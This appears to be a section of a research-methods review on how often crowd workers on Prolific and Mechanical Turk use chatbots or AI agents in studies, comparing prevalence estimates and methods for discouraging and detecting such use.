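The best-known early estimate comes from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers $1 per summary to condense medical abstracts to about 100 words, and collected 46 summaries. They trained a classifier on older human summaries and ChatGPT summaries, then used it to estimate that workers had used AI for 33–46% of the new ones, depending on the classifier's threshold. Because there were so few summaries, the 95% intervals for the two ends of that range together run from 20% to 61%.

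This estimate is now mostly of historical interest. The task also made it unusually tempting to use a chatbot, since summarising an abstract is laborious for a person and easy for a chatbot. Workers would be more tempted to use one to compare two long answers than two short tweets, since asking about the tweets may take longer than reading them.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, observed AI use much more directly. They studied 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, had donated their ChatGPT histories to an earlier study and later shared their Prolific records. The researchers looked for ChatGPT messages sent during a Prolific task and used an AI model to assess whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer. They found that it had contributed to 7,100 of 712,930 submissions, or 1.00% (95% interval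 0.72% to 1.32%), and found no increase between December 2022 and February 2026.

Over two thirds of these people had used ChatGPT on a submission at least once, but they averaged about 1,750 submissions each, so many may have used it only rarely.

Of the assisted submissions, 52.6% involved bounded answers, such as choices and ratings, and 55.1% involved attitudes, preferences or other subjective answers. Asking workers to press a key instead of writing therefore doesn't prevent AI use. Assistance was also more common in longer and better-paid tasks, so the rate of assistance in a session of 76 comparisons might be above 1%.

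The share of individual judgements that come from ChatGPT is probably lower than the share of submissions that used it. In 40% of assisted submissions, the worker had only one exchange with ChatGPT. In the rest, the time between the first and last messages was typically 29% of the time spent on the task. Workers seem to ask about particular questions. In a chatbot comparison, those could well be the ones about conversations they don't understand.

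The 1% figure could be too high for workers in general, because the study looked at weekly ChatGPT users, who probably use it more on Prolific than others do. It could also be too low. The study did not cover other AI services, which 76.5% of these users used more than once a month, or count help that only explained a question. People who used ChatGPT against the rules may also have been less willing to share their Prolific records. Those who didn't share them used ChatGPT about as much overall as those who did, which is reassuring, but we don't know what they used it for.

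Sehgal and colleagues found that 21 workers, or 5% of the sample, accounted for 64.1% of the AI-assisted submissions. Without these workers, the overall rate of assisted submissions would have been 0.40%. These figures imply that even these 21 workers used AI on only about one submission in 18, on average.

If workers use AI in 1% of sessions, there is about a 92% chance that a study with eight sessions will include no AI use. But if one worker has a chatbot answer every comparison, an eighth of the judgements will come from AI.

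Workers rarely lost money for using ChatGPT. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, compared with 99.7% of the others. Where the instructions had clearly prohibited AI, researchers had made a payment decision on 60 assisted submissions, and they approved all of them. Some of these researchers may have noticed the AI use and left the data out, but more likely most didn't notice.

### How often a program does the whole task

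Westwood (2025) showed in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* that AI agents can pass conventional checks. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) objected in *Reply to Westwood* that this does not show how many agents are taking part. An agent would also need an account with a credible history and would need to avoid detection by the platform over many studies. Two of the five critics have worked for or advised Prolific, but the argument is sound. The argument applies much less to a worker who asks a chatbot for help, because that worker already has a credible account.

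Two studies have since looked for AI agents on several platforms. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms and used software to look for signs of automation. The software flagged 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform.

Most of the flagged responses probably did not come from modern AI. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, they showed poor comprehension and consistency, while the chatbots that the researchers tested on the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. The flagged responses looked more like those of simple scripted bots, which have existed for decades and which ordinary attention checks are more likely to catch.

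Prolific funded the study, employed two of its authors and created the detector. Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders could not verify the results because Prolific had not shared the detector with them. This is a fair objection, particularly because low rates of AI use are good for Prolific's business.

The other study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), first tried 12 detection tests on several AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. The researchers kept the five tests that agents often failed and people rarely failed. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. Online, the figure was 6.0% on Prolific, 41.0% on Mechanical Turk and between 8.6% and 19.6% on the other five platforms.

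These percentages are not estimates of how many respondents were agents. A person who looked up an answer or pasted text could also fail, and the difference between Prolific respondents and the people tested in person was not statistically significant. The tests could also miss agents. They never caught one that was built with full knowledge of them, but it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1.

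The suspect responses changed one result. The survey asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, and the average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk, compared with 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed everyone who failed a test, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22 and no longer differed significantly from the in-person one.

### Why the estimates differ

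Estimates vary widely even within Prolific. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the summarisation task on Prolific. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, looked for answers that people could not have typed themselves. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, used respondents' copying, pasting and other behaviour to find AI-assisted answers in a survey about drones and privacy.

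| Study | Task on Prolific | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Summarising a medical abstract | A classifier judged the summary AI-written | 33–35% of summaries |
| Asher and colleagues | Three studies with typed answers | Pasted text or too few keystrokes | About 9% of participants |
| Xu and Malkin | Five-minute survey | At least one written answer that seemed AI-assisted | 8% of participants |
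| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | Survey with detection tests | Failing any of five tests | 6.0% of participants |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | The same survey | Failing the typing test | 1.5% of participants |
| Sehgal and colleagues | More than 127,000 studies of all kinds | ChatGPT contributed to an answer | 1.0% of submissions |

The highest figure comes from the task that a chatbot makes easiest. The two rows from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues cover the same 200 people, but the share is four times as high when it includes anyone who failed any of five tests instead of just one test. Each extra test can catch more AI use, but it can also flag more people who are just doing something unusual.

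The platform matters at least as much. When Xu and Malkin ran the same survey on Mechanical Turk, they flagged 84% of participants, far more than the 41.0% and 11–16% in the other two studies, partly because they counted anyone who had AI help with even one written answer. All three studies found the highest rate on Mechanical Turk, which Amazon says has since closed permanently.

For a chatbot comparison on Prolific, the 1% figure is probably the best starting point because it covers choices as well as writing. The rate could easily be higher in a long session full of unfamiliar slang.

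### Discouraging and excluding AI use

The simplest measure is to ask workers not to use AI. On the summarisation task, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that a direct request reduced AI use from 27.6% to 24.0%. Also showing the abstract as an image, so that workers couldn't copy the text, brought the estimate down to 15.9%, but this is much less effective now that chatbots can read screenshots. Xu and Malkin flagged AI use by four of 50 Prolific participants who weren't asked to avoid it and none of 50 who were, but a difference that small could be chance.

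The request should say what counts as using AI. A researcher might allow workers to look up slang but not to ask an AI which reply is better. Workers could report when they look something up, which would also help researchers identify conversations that are hard to understand.

Identity checks make it harder for one person to run many accounts. CloudResearch says people must match a selfie to a government ID before taking surveys on its Connect panel, and Prolific says it verifies IDs too. These are the vendors' own claims. Even if the checks work perfectly, they only show who owns an account, and the owner can still ask a chatbot.

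Prolific also offers researchers two authenticity checks. One is meant to detect AI agents, and Prolific claims it was 100% accurate in a test with 125 people and five agents that each took the survey 25 times. An agent unlike those five might get past the check. The other is meant to detect people using AI to write answers, but *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* describes it as covering only free-text questions, so it wouldn't help when workers just choose A, B or C.

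Under its guarantee, Prolific promises researchers double the cost of any submission from an AI agent, but only if Prolific's own agent check flags it.

Even a check with a low error rate can be wrong about many of the people it flags when AI use is rare. Prolific says that its check on written answers wrongly flags 0.6% of people. If 1% of 10,000 submissions are AI-assisted, the check would wrongly flag about 59 of the other 9,900. Even if it caught all 100 assisted submissions, 37% of those it flagged would have been written without AI. This is a good reason not to refuse payment because of a single flag.

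Platforms can detect AI use better than individual researchers can if they vet workers across many studies, as Sehgal and colleagues recommend. Even heavy ChatGPT users had help on only about one submission in 18, so a researcher who sees one session from such a worker will usually see one completed without help. A platform has thousands of submissions from the same person and can look for a pattern. It would need to check choices as well as written answers, or it would miss about half of the assisted submissions.

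Researchers can do some vetting themselves by recruiting in two stages, as *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) suggests. They recruit widely for a first study, then invite only the people who gave high-quality data to the main study. For a chatbot comparison, the first stage could include a few comparisons with typed reasons and some factual questions about the conversations. With consent, researchers could also record how workers type.

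A high score in the first stage should not be enough for an invitation to the main study. Asher and colleagues found that the people they flagged outscored the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, so inviting the top scorers could fill the main study with AI users. It is safer to invite people whose reasons appear to be their own, whichever chatbot they prefer. Some may still start using AI in the main study, particularly if it is longer or pays more.

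### Finding copied choices

When workers answer only by pressing keys, the researcher has no writing to check for signs of AI use. Agreement between workers is a poor substitute, because people who copy from the same chatbot will agree with each other unusually often. A rule that removes workers for low agreement could keep everyone who copies and remove careful workers who disagree with the chatbot.

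Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose measuring what workers' answers have in common beyond what an AI model would have said. The researcher asks an AI model to judge the same comparisons, then groups the comparisons by its answer. Within each group, the researcher measures how often a worker agrees with another worker on the same comparison, and subtracts how often their answers match on two different comparisons.

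Suppose that, in the comparisons where the AI model prefers VHRED, careful workers choose VHRED 80% of the time, and two of them agree on the same comparison 80% of the time. Their answers on different comparisons match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, so each scores 80 − 68 = 12 points. A worker who copies the AI model always chooses VHRED in this group. The copier's answer matches a careful worker's 80% of the time, whether the comparison is the same or different, so the copier scores 0.

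Random clickers also score about 0, so the method can find them too. But a careful worker whose taste has little in common with other people's will also score low. The method works best when whoever applies it uses the same AI model as the workers. In the researchers' tests on subjective labels, its assumptions held well enough only for simple cheating, such as copying some answers and giving honest ones elsewhere. A worker who forms an opinion first and then lets a chatbot change it is much harder to detect.
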